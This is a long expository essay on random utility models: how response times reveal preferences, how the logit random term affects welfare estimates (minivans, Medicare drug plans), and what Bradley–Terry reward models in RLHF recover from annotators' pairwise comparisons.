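Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that such lopsided distributions arise naturally in models where a taste parameter varies. Bhatia and Loomes's chooser is an example, even if she makes no mistakes. She usually prefers the sure five dollars, but averaged over all values of α, the gamble's utility is about 0.18 higher. This average is meaningful only if her utilities on different occasions share a common unit, and we cannot establish that from her choices alone.

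### How long the answer takes

People usually answer faster when they have a clear preference than when the options are nearly tied. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about options A and B until the balance of evidence reaches the threshold for one of them, and she then chooses that option. The larger the difference in value, the more strongly the balance drifts towards the better option, which makes her choices both faster and more consistent.

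In the simplest version, let v be the drift towards A, let both thresholds lie at a distance k from the starting point, and take the noise as the unit. If P is the probability of choosing A, then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vk)) and average time = (k/v) · (2P − 1).

The first equation is the logit formula, and the second shows what response times add. If one person has half the drift of another but waits for twice as much evidence, the two choose A equally often, but the person with the lower drift takes four times as long. So when two people both choose A 90 per cent of the time, the slower one may have a weaker preference and be more cautious.

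The model implies that people spend longest on the choices where they have least to gain. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this looks paradoxical to an economist, but point out that discovering one is indifferent takes longer than recognizing a clear preference. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites evidence that journal editors take longer over a paper when its quality makes the decision close.

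In the final version of *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) show how response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. They don't need the drift-diffusion model either. They assume only that a person answers faster when the utility difference at that moment is larger, and that the relationship between difference and speed is the same whichever option she picks. Let p be the probability that she chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of her A choices and B choices that she makes within t seconds. If

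p · F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_B(t) for every t,

then A has at least as high a utility as B on average. In other words, wherever the analyst stops the clock, she must have chosen A at least as often as B by then.

Suppose that 25 of her 70 choices of A and 5 of her 30 choices of B took less than a second, and that A also led at every other time cutoff. Since quick choices reflect large differences, A was better by any given amount at least as often as B was, so the average must favor A. If 28 choices of B had taken less than a second instead of 5, A would no longer lead at every cutoff. The same would happen if A were better by 1 on 70 occasions and B by 10 on 30, because every choice of B would be faster than any choice of A. In either case the analyst would draw no conclusion, which is better than wrongly concluding that A has the higher average.

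At the longest response time, the condition only requires that she chose A at least half the time. So it can never support the option she chose less often, but it can show when the majority choice is a reliable guide to the average utilities.

Benkert and colleagues report that, in data Clithero published in 2018, the condition revealed a preference for slightly more than 60 per cent of the choices that varied. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the condition always recovers the preference if their assumptions about speed hold and the noise is symmetric, as it is in the logit and probit models. So for the other choices, nearly 40 per cent, either the noise was asymmetric, the assumptions about speed were false, or there were too few answers to show the true pattern.

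Other researchers have used the condition to test whether apparent violations of standard theory are just noise. According to Benkert and colleagues, a sizable fraction of the choices that violate stochastic transitivity in several experiments reveal intransitive preferences. Another study concluded that preferences rather than noise explain the common ratio effect, the reversal between a sure $8 and a chance of $10. This is evidence against attributing the whole effect to varying taste and errors, which can produce it in Bhatia and Loomes's model. But the finding concerns average utility, so it does not show that a person has the same preference every time she chooses.

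Response times can also help compare the strength of two preferences if the noise is symmetric. Suppose a person chooses A over B 70 times in 100, and A's average advantage is D. The advantage falls below zero on 30 occasions, so by symmetry it exceeds 2D on 30 others. If she chooses faster when the advantage is larger, those are the 30 fastest of her 70 choices of A, and the slowest of the 30 shows how long she takes when the advantage is 2D. In general, the relevant choices are the fastest (1 − p)/p of her choices of A, where p is the probability that she chooses A. If she chooses A over C 90 times in 100, they are the fastest 10 of the 90. If the slowest of those 10 is faster than the slowest of the 30, her average preference for A over C is stronger than her average preference for A over B.

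If the slowest of those 30 choices over B took 1.2 seconds and the slowest of those 10 choices over C took 1.5 seconds, then A's average advantage over B is larger. She therefore prefers C to B, even though A beats C more often than it beats B. An analyst who measured strength by frequency would conclude that she prefers B to C.

This comparison assumes that the same utility difference takes equally long to recognize in both pairs, but similarity may again affect the result. The woman choosing between Paris plus a dollar and plain Paris would probably answer at once, although the two options differ little in value. An analyst who compared her speed with the time she takes to choose between Paris and the seaside could overestimate the value of the dollar. The condition for revealing a preference within one pair avoids this problem because the two options are equally similar each time she chooses.

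Benkert and colleagues address the problem by letting the relationship between utility difference and response speed vary from pair to pair. They re-examined the predictions that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had made from Clithero's data about pairs not used in the analysis. The predictions that hold under more variation in this relationship were more accurate.

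## Whether the random term counts towards welfare

Economists use estimated utilities to judge policies such as product bans and subsidies. With a random utility model, they have to decide whether the random term counts as part of the benefit a person gets from the option she picks. It counts if it is part of her taste, but if it is a misjudgment, she gets only the fixed utility, however attractive the option looked when she chose it. This decision can change whether a policy is judged beneficial or harmful, even when the analyst knows every choice probability exactly.

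### The logsum

The standard method counts the random term towards welfare. Small and Rosen (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, adapted the usual tools of welfare economics to choices between separate options, including those described by the logit model. They were mainly interested in the losses that taxes cause and the value of better quality.

On this approach, the person gets the highest total utility on the menu each time she chooses. In the logit model, the average of that highest total is

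W(M) = ln(sum of e^u(x) over all options x in menu M),

provided that the random terms average zero. Economists call this the logsum. Gumbel draws in their usual form average 0.577, which adds the same amount to every menu's welfare and so makes no difference to comparisons.

The alarm clocks from the derivation of the logit formula show where the logsum comes from. If A's clock rings seven times an hour on average and B's rings three times, the two together behave like one clock that rings ten times an hour. The better of the two options on each occasion is therefore worth as much, on average, as a single option with a value v of 10, whose fixed utility is ln 10. For any menu, the logsum is the logarithm of the sum of the v's.

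If an option's fixed utility rises slightly, the logsum rises by the increase multiplied by the option's choice probability. This makes sense if choices follow taste, because an improvement to the red bus benefits a commuter only on days she takes it. As with score differences, dividing by the utility of a dollar converts the result into dollars. *Welfare analysis of discrete choices based on a direct utility function* (2015) derives the same measure in a different way and describes its use in transport economics.

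### Removing the worse option

Suppose two options have fixed utilities of 1 and 0, and the scale parameter is 1. The person then chooses the first option 73.1 per cent of the time. A regulator is considering whether to remove the second option.

If the random term is taste, her welfare with both options is ln(e + 1), or 1.313. With only the first it is 1, so removing the second lowers her welfare by 0.313, because she can no longer choose it on the days when she likes it better.

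If the random term is error, her expected welfare with both options is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0, or 0.731. Removing the second option raises this to 1, a gain of 0.269, because she can no longer pick it by mistake. If each extra dollar in price lowers an option's score by 0.2, that gain is worth about $1.34 per choice. If the random term counts towards her welfare, removing the option instead costs her about $1.57 per choice.

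The gain is even larger if she makes an effort to avoid mistakes. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of effortful precision, the effort of choosing the better option 73.1 per cent of the time reduces her utility by 0.111 more than tossing a coin would. With only one option, she avoids that effort too.

| What the random term represents | Both options | Only the better one | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
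| Taste | 1.313 | 1 | −0.313 |
| Error | 0.731 | 1 | +0.269 |
| Error that she works to reduce | 0.620 | 1 | +0.380 |

All three rows fit the same choices. The first two differ by 0.582, the average random term of the option she picks, which is above zero because she tends to pick an option when its random term is high. If a fraction s of every random term is taste and the rest is error, her welfare with both options is 0.731 + 0.582s. Removing the worse option then helps her if s is below 0.46 and harms her if it is above, but we can't infer s from her choices.

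On the disagreement reading, 0.313 is the average loss across a population. The 73.1 per cent of people who prefer the first option lose nothing, and the others lose 1.165 each. Adding up their losses assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone, and we cannot infer that from choices either.

Even if an analyst is sure that the variation reflects taste, the size of the loss depends on the distribution he assumes for the random terms. If they are normal instead of Gumbel, the same 73.1 per cent and the same average difference of 1 give a loss of about 0.27. The loss could be much larger than either figure if people rarely choose the second option but care about it intensely when they do.

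The readings can also disagree about whether improving an option raises welfare. Suppose the fixed utilities are 2 and 0, and a subsidy raises the second to 0.5. If the random term counts towards welfare, welfare is the logsum, which rises from 2.127 to 2.201. On the error reading, welfare falls from 1.762 to 1.726, because people mistake the worse option for the better one 18 per cent of the time instead of 12, and the loss from the extra mistakes outweighs the gain from the subsidy.

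### Duplicates and minivans

Counting independent random terms as taste makes every extra option valuable, even an exact copy, which is the red bus/blue bus problem applied to welfare. If the only option on the menu has a fixed utility of 1, adding an identical one raises the logsum from 1 to 1.693 (an increase of ln 2). With ten identical options in all, the logsum is 3.303, and it grows without limit as more copies are added.

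Treating the random terms as error doesn't solve the problem. If the menu has options with utilities of 1 and 0 and someone adds a copy of the worse one, welfare on this reading falls from 0.731 to 0.576, because the model predicts that she will pick the better option only 57.6 per cent of the time. But if the copies are identical, adding one shouldn't make her more likely to choose the worse option. In both cases, the mistake is assuming that the random terms are independent.

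Economists who estimate the value of new products have to face this problem, because a new product always arrives with a new random term. Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, studied the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in 1984. He estimated how much money buyers would have needed to be equally well off if there had been no minivans. He used four versions of the logit model and split each estimate into a part that came from the vehicles' recorded features and a part that came from the random term:

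| Model | Average compensation | From recorded features | From the random term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Corrected for unrecorded quality | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Tastes for features also vary | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Data on buyers also added | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

The plain logit model implies that buyers strongly disliked the minivan's recorded features and bought it because of an even stronger liking that the data don't explain. It also implies that they would have paid $22,374 on average for a vehicle that cost about $8,700. Petrin thought this unlikely, since Chrysler could then have charged far more, and buyers had many cheaper vehicles to choose from.

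The formula itself produces numbers like these. If a product has a share s of the market, removing it lowers the logsum by −ln(1 − s). When s is small, that is close to one unit of utility per buyer, whether the product is a minivan or a car with an unusual paint color. The dollar loss per buyer is therefore slightly more than one divided by the utility of a dollar. Petrin's correction for unrecorded quality nearly doubled the estimated weight on price, and the compensation fell by nearly half.

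With data on buyers, the model relied much less on the random term, because it could attribute minivan purchases to family size and income. The average minivan buyer's household had 3.86 members, compared with 2.58 for the country as a whole. But the random term still accounts for $396 of the final $1,247, or nearly a third. Petrin counts all of that as taste, although the buyer data don't show what it is.

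Ackerberg and Rysman (2005), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models*, criticized how such models treat the number of products. In a real market, a new product may resemble existing ones in ways the analyst does not record, so each addition may bring less variety than the last. The usual logit models largely exclude this crowding, even when they allow tastes to vary. Ackerberg and Rysman used simulated data to show that this restriction can bias estimates of what additional products are worth, and they proposed an alternative model. If a menu contains n exact copies of a product, subtracting ln n from the utility of each cancels the spurious welfare gain. If the products are only somewhat alike, the analyst has to estimate the size of the correction.

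### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

The worked example closely resembles Medicare Part D, the drug insurance program in which Abaluck and Adams-Prassl later studied inattention. When the program began in 2006, the typical member could choose from more than 40 stand-alone plans. Claudio Lucarelli, Jeffrey Prince and Kosali Simon estimated that limiting the number of plans would cause sizeable losses. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) object that this study assumes members choose optimally, and under that assumption restricting their choice can only harm them.

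Abaluck and Gruber used the prescription records of 477,393 people to calculate what each person would have paid under each available plan. Only 12.2 per cent had chosen the cheapest plan, and choosing it would have saved people an average of 30.9 per cent of their spending. The typical person could have saved 23.3 per cent without accepting more variable costs, so a wish for protection against unexpected bills would not explain all of the extra spending.

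They then fitted a logit model and compared its weights with those of a well-informed person. For her, a dollar of premium should matter as much as a dollar she expects to pay at the pharmacy. In the versions that allowed for differences between insurers, the fitted weight on premiums was more than five times the weight on expected pharmacy costs. A plan's other financial features should matter to her only through their effect on her own costs and risks. The basic plan leaves a range of spending, the "donut hole", uncovered. Yet people appeared willing to pay over $300 more for full coverage of this gap than the coverage would save them. About 10 per cent bought it whether their drug spending was low or high.

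To measure the harm, Abaluck and Gruber defined a second utility function for judging choices instead of predicting them. It gives premiums and pharmacy costs equal weight, includes the variability of costs and the quality of the plan, and leaves out the random term. By this standard, choosing the best plan would have improved welfare by 27 per cent of total costs. In a 2009 version of the study, they calculated that limiting people to the three plans with the lowest average costs would probably have raised welfare. In the published article, they are more cautious about restricting choice, because limiting people to a random selection of plans would not help, regulators might be unable to identify the good plans, and fewer plans might mean less competition.

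The evidence for unequal weights is stronger than the case for leaving out the random term. Few people would defend treating a dollar of premium as worth five dollars at the pharmacy, or paying more for identical electricity. But someone may choose a more expensive plan because she trusts the insurer for a good reason that the quality rating misses. Her reason is then part of the random term, and if she were moved to the cheaper plan, she would lose something that the 27 per cent does not include. Abaluck and Gruber acknowledge that their models do not distinguish people who pick a trusted plan to save time from people who misjudge their costs.

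Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) challenged the finding in a comment, arguing that a model without psychological biases could also explain the choices. Using tests that do not require a particular formula for utility, they found that 79 per cent of enrollment decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory, assuming full information. They also found that ruling out biases improved the model's predictions of choices not used to fit it.

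The figures of 79 and 12.2 per cent are compatible because a person can pass this kind of test without choosing the cheapest plan, as long as some consistent preference would make her plan the best one for her. Abaluck and Gruber objected in their 2016 reply that such tests are inherently conservative about detecting mistakes. They reported that their model passed the proposed checks and fit the data better than the standard model on comprehensive measures. They also examined how their results changed under other assumptions about welfare, especially about the roles of insurers' brands and unobserved characteristics.

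Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) answered in *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber* that the reply rested on mistaken claims and obscured many areas of agreement. Neither side's evidence on prediction can settle the whole dispute. If people reliably pay extra for a brand, a model that includes the brand will predict their choices better, whether they have a good reason to like it or have been misled by advertising. The analyst still has to decide whether to count the brand as a benefit.

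An experiment that Abaluck and Gruber describe is more informative about mistakes. Jeffrey Kling and colleagues told some members what each plan would cost them, given the drugs they took. These members were more likely to switch plans and ended up with lower costs. Their own later choices are evidence that a lack of information had influenced their earlier ones. Those who learned the costs but did not switch may have had a reason that the cost figures do not capture, or may have found switching too much trouble.

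### Welfare without a verdict on the random term

The method in Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) assigns no utility to the random term, because it ranks two options only when a person's unimpaired choices between them agree. In the worked example, the person chooses the second option 26.9 per cent of the time, so the analyst cannot say whether removing that option would help her unless he has evidence that those choices were mistakes.

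The method can still give useful bounds. Suppose one person valued the coffee mug at $7.12 as an owner and $3.12 as a chooser, like the median students in that experiment. The method would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5. It becomes very demanding when choices are repeated, because picking the worse option once in a thousand unimpaired choices is enough to undo the ranking.

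Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, always obtain a ranking, though it may tie with others. They look for the ranking under which the person's choices involve the smallest total welfare loss. In the basic version, the loss from each choice is the number of available options she ranks above the one she took. Suppose she chooses from A, B and C 100 times and takes A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. If her ranking is A, B, C, the total loss is 30 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 70. If it is A, C, B, the loss is 80, and every other ranking gives a larger loss, so the method selects A, B, C. They call the smallest total loss the swaps index, because it counts how many options would have to swap places with the chosen one to put it on top.

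*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* discusses an older method, by Houtman and Maks, which finds the largest part of the data that fits a single ranking. In this example it would keep the 50 choices of A and discard the rest, leaving no way to tell whether B was better than C. The swaps index can rank B and C, because it treats choosing a third-best option as a worse mistake than choosing a second-best one. But in its basic form it measures a mistake by the number of better options passed over, so missing an extra cent counts as much as missing a fortune.

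For choices between two options, the swaps index ranks first the one the person chooses more often. A regulator who relied on it in the worked example would conclude that the first option was better and that the person would lose nothing if the second disappeared. That is correct if the random term is error, but removing the second option harms her if her taste changes. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the index recovers a person's true preference under many models of imperfect choice. Lu and Netzer extended the result to ordinary consumer demand under a condition that only some models satisfy. The index fails for the shopper who prefers laptop A but often overlooks it. It ranks B first, and a shop that stocked only B would deprive her of A.

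## What fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model recovers

Developers of language models also turn people's choices into scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual justification is that each response has a true quality and people's comparisons are noisy evidence of it. The fitting procedure is the same whether or not that is true, so we can ask what it recovers without making that assumption.

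### From comparisons to a trained model

An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the one she prefers. Developers collect many such answers, usually from many annotators, and use them to train a network called a reward model, which gives each response a single score r. Each comparison adds a loss of

ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

and training looks for the scores with the smallest total loss. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.313 if the chosen response leads by 1 and rises to 1.313 if it trails by 1. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's answer, so the best scores are those that make the collected answers most probable.

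The developers then train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical form, in which the language model maximizes

(average score of its responses) − (1/β) · (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the response probabilities have not changed and grows as they move away from where they started. A larger β weakens the penalty. If training could set every probability freely, the best model would produce response y to a given prompt with a probability proportional to

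π₀(y) · e^(β · r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability. This is the logit formula with an extra weight for responses the model already tended to produce, much like the weight for prior beliefs in Matějka and McKay's formula.

Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect the fitted choice probabilities and the trained model, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither. Fang and colleagues note that a single ranking of all the options requires a connected network of comparisons. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so their answers do not directly show whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

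Small differences in score can have large effects. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores 0.305 higher than the other. After training, the model will give the higher-scoring response 1.4 times as often as the other if β is 1, and 21 times as often if β is 10.

### The closest fit to the observed shares

If each response has a true reward, and annotators choose by that reward plus independent Gumbel noise, a flexible enough reward model will recover the differences between the true rewards as the data grow. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This assumption applies the error reading to a whole group. The paper objects that people can legitimately disagree about how an AI should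 behave because they have different values.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons instead. For any two responses, let q be the share of their comparisons that the first one wins, and let p be the share implied by the fitted scores. Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the average over all pairs of

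q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. This is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Training therefore looks for the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the observed shares, whatever produced those shares.

If some set of scores reproduces every share exactly, the best fit will be exact too. But an exact fit doesn't show that annotators were responding to a hidden reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that an exact fit always exists if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. Suppose a developer labels the output of a good language model "chosen" and the output of a worse one "rejected", without anyone comparing the responses. The Bradley–Terry model still fits these data exactly. A response that the good model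 writes 6 per cent of the time and the worse one 2 per cent of the time gets a score of ln 3, or 1.10, relative to a response that both write equally often.

Other data allow no exact fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which annotators as a group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Three equally common rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, would produce these shares. To match them, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2, which is impossible. The closest fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

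Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable part of the loss in two. The first part arises because the reward model fails to distinguish responses that annotators distinguish, and the second because no scores can reproduce the shares that remain. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing cycles. The extra detail cannot worsen the best attainable fit, because the scores need not depend on it. In experiments on three preference datasets, however, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so training may not find the best-fitting scores.

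### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

If the reward model can give each response any score and the comparisons are between randomly drawn responses, the scores in the closest fit provably rank the responses in the order of their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the eighteenth century.

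Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raise the score of one response slightly and leave the others alone. The loss then changes at a rate proportional to

(its average fitted share) − (its average observed share),

where both averages are against a randomly drawn alternative. At the minimum this rate must be zero for every response, so each response's average fitted share equals its Borda score. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as an even split, the average fitted share depends on the response's own score through the same increasing function for every response. A higher fitted score therefore always goes with a higher Borda score.

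Zermelo's work on the Bradley–Terry model already contained the equality of the averages, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) connects the result to RLHF. The proof uses only the observed shares, so the theorem holds whether the answers varied because of error, changing taste or disagreement. The theorem requires the best-fitting scores to be finite, which they are not if one response wins every comparison. A common remedy is to add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged if every pair is compared equally often.

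### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose three annotators rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and the data contain equal numbers of each comparison. The best fit puts B above A by 0.305 and A above C by 1.241:

| Comparison | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit misses every share by 18 percentage points, but it matches each option's average win rate against the other two, which is 60 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of the annotators prefer A to B and the same 60 per cent rank A first.

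B does well because all five annotators rank it first or second, whereas two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favors such compromises over responses with narrower but stronger support, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. *Distributional Preference Learning* explains that the rule also gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than an average of people's utilities would. One can defend B as the fairest choice for these five people, but that defense relies on a view about how to settle their disagreement, which they never expressed.

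Small changes in procedure can put A first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the answers about each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. Here, A would then win every comparison with B or C and get the highest score. Using the majority's choice makes sense if the minority's answers are mistakes, but otherwise it discards the views of two people out of five.

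The fitted scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A and B get the same score. If they contain ten times as many, A's score is 0.31 higher than B's. The annotators' rankings are the same in both cases, but the fit gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often, so adding comparisons of A with B brings the scores closer to the 60 per cent preference for A over B.

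A single annotator could also have produced these shares. Perhaps she holds the first ranking 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent of the time, so A is most often her favourite. Or she may always rank A over B over C, but find A so different from the others that she errs in 40 per cent of the comparisons involving it and never when comparing B with C. The fit would then put B above A even though she always prefers A.

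Errors like these violate strong stochastic transitivity, so the standard logit error model rules them out. If a single annotator errs as the logit model assumes, and her choices are not certain, the score differences equal her utility differences divided by the scale of the noise. This interpretation depends on why her answers varied, but the scores rank the options in order of Borda score whatever the reason.

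### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, so a dataset may contain many versions of one answer and few of another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this imbalance can change the fitted scores substantially, even if annotators treat the versions as equally good.

In their example, 40 per cent of annotators rank A over B over C, 30 per cent rank C over A over B, and 30 per cent rank B over C over A. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks a response over the next one in her ranking about 91 per cent of the time. In the pooled answers, A beats B 64 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent, and C beats A 55 per cent. On average, A wins 54 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 50 per cent and C wins 46 per cent, so A gets the highest score.

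If we add an exact copy of C, A and B each face C twice. A usually loses to C and B usually beats it, so A's average falls to 51 per cent, B's rises to 55 per cent, and B gets the highest score.

The red bus/blue bus problem concerns menus of three or more options, but here annotators always choose between two. The copy matters because no single set of scores fits the pooled shares exactly. If one did, the copy could take C's score and every pair would still fit. In this example, disagreement among annotators prevents an exact fit, but a single annotator whose ranking changed could produce the same pooled shares and the same result.

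Procaccia and colleagues also tried this with text, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate annotators who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art or romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave the highest average score to descriptions that emphasized romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions that emphasized art had the highest average score. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim to know how common the problem is in practice.

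Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates then split one region's weight between them. When Procaccia and colleagues used these weights on the Paris data, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the scores. The developer still has to choose a measure of closeness, and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to that choice. A measure based on wording, for example, might treat two answers as near-duplicates even though they give opposite advice.

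### When everyone agrees and the fit reverses them

If every annotator has a transitive ranking and prefers A to B, a reward model that can give each response any score must put A above B. Anyone who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it, so A has the higher Borda score. The same argument applies to one annotator whose ranking changes but is always transitive. The conclusion also holds if her errors follow the standard error models, because those models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. It can fail if her errors depend on how hard a pair is to compare. For example, she may always pick A over B but waver more when comparing A with several other responses than when comparing B with them. B could then have the higher Borda score.

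In practice, a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates every score from features of the response using the same parameters. As a result, fitting the model cannot set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that for the logistic loss, and for a broad class of other losses, the best linear fit can score response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A.

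Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with a simple example that has only one annotator. To put numbers on it, suppose each response has two features, and she values a response at half its first feature plus its second:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to her | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
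| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

She ranks A first, C second and B third, and she answers every comparison accordingly. Suppose also that the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. A differs from the other two by about 1 on the first feature, while B and C hardly differ. The loss is therefore lowest with almost all the weight on the first feature, which gives A a large lead over both. This weighting also scores C slightly below B, although she always prefers C. Weights proportional to her own would rank all three correctly, but A's lead would be less than half as large and the total loss would be higher.

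The reversal happens because the weights are limited and some comparisons affect the loss much more than others. Variation in answers plays no part, since this annotator has one fixed ranking and never makes a mistake. When several annotators disagree about a pair, their disagreement keeps the weights small even if the developer imposes no limit, because a large score difference in either direction incurs a heavy loss from those who chose the other option.

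In Ge and colleagues' example, two groups of annotators rank six responses, arranged as three pairs of near-duplicates. The groups disagree about how to rank the pairs, but everyone prefers the same member of the last pair. Because the two members have almost the same features, their comparison has little influence on the weights, and the fitted model ranks them in the opposite order. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains an incorrect value but that the theorem still holds after the value is corrected.

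More flexible reward models can still reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They also showed that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the data are balanced, meaning that the feature differences between compared responses are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. Even with such data, a linear fit can go against a majority.

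Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur with real rankings. Their data came from 2,710 groups of five people, each of whom had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They repeatedly sampled 500 groups, represented each statement by 768 features from an existing language model, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model. On average, the fitted model reversed 2.2 per cent of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7 per cent of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

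Their own method also produced a linear reward, but it penalized reversals directly and cut these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent, so most of the reversals were avoidable with the same features. The rates may differ for reward models in actual use, because developers often train the features along with the weights.

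## Noise within annotators and disagreement between them

The pooled probability, or the share of all annotators' answers that favor response A over response B, combines noise within annotators and disagreement between them. Dong and colleagues write it as an average of the annotators' own choice probabilities:

P(A over B) = average over annotators i of 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))),

where uᵢ is annotator i's own utility and the scale parameter is 1 for everyone. Noise keeps each annotator's probability away from 0 and 1, while disagreement makes the probabilities differ from one annotator to the next.

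An average of logit curves is generally not a logit curve. Suppose one annotator picks response A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. By the logit formula, she picks A over C 98.8 per cent of the time. A second annotator guesses, picking each response half the time. Averaging their shares gives 70 per cent for A over B, 70 per cent for B over C and 74.4 per cent for A over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two shares imply 84.5 per cent for the third. No set of scores fits the pooled answers, even though each annotator's choices fit the formula and the two annotators don't have opposite preferences.

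The average is less misleading when all the preferences are weak. The logistic curve is almost a straight line near its middle, so the pooled share is about one half plus a quarter of the average utility difference. The curve flattens further out. An annotator who prefers A by 5 picks it 99.3 per cent of the time, and one who prefers it by 10 picks it less than one percentage point more often.

### The same 70 per cent with opposite averages

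Suppose everyone favors A by 0.847. Each annotator then picks A 70 per cent of the time, and so does the group.

In another population, 80 per cent favor A by 1.946 and the other 20 per cent favor B by 10. The majority picks A 87.5 per cent of the time, and the minority almost never does. A's pooled share is 0.8 × 0.875, which is again 70 per cent. But A's average advantage is

0.8 × 1.946 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.44,

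so average utility favors B. If the minority favored B by 5 instead, A's share would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, yet average utility would favor A by 0.56.

All of this assumes that utilities are comparable across people, but the logit formula measures each annotator's utility in units of her own noise. If the minority's noise were a tenth as large as the majority's, the minority's lead of 10 would be a lead of 1 in the majority's units, and the average would favor A by 1.36.

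*Distributional Preference Learning* gives an example in which it seems reasonable to compare how much different users gain or lose. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but low-income students need the information to work out how to afford college. Training on the pooled answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users a little and harms the low-income students a great deal.

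*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no method can always rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ordinary fit may get the order wrong even if the majority favors the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Apart from some unusual distributions, it gets the order right if utilities vary around their averages independently and in the same way for every response. This condition fails for the Pell Grant, because students' views differ much more about it than about most other advice.

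### Measuring consistency

One might try to measure disagreement by checking how often two annotators pick the same response. For a single pair, however, this rate follows from the pooled probability. If A's share is 70 per cent, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the time, whatever caused the split. What differs is how often one annotator reverses her own answer when she sees the pair again, assuming that her two answers are independent given her utilities:

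| Population | A's share | Two annotators agree | One annotator reverses | A's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone favors A by 0.847 | 70% | 58% | 42% | 0.85 |
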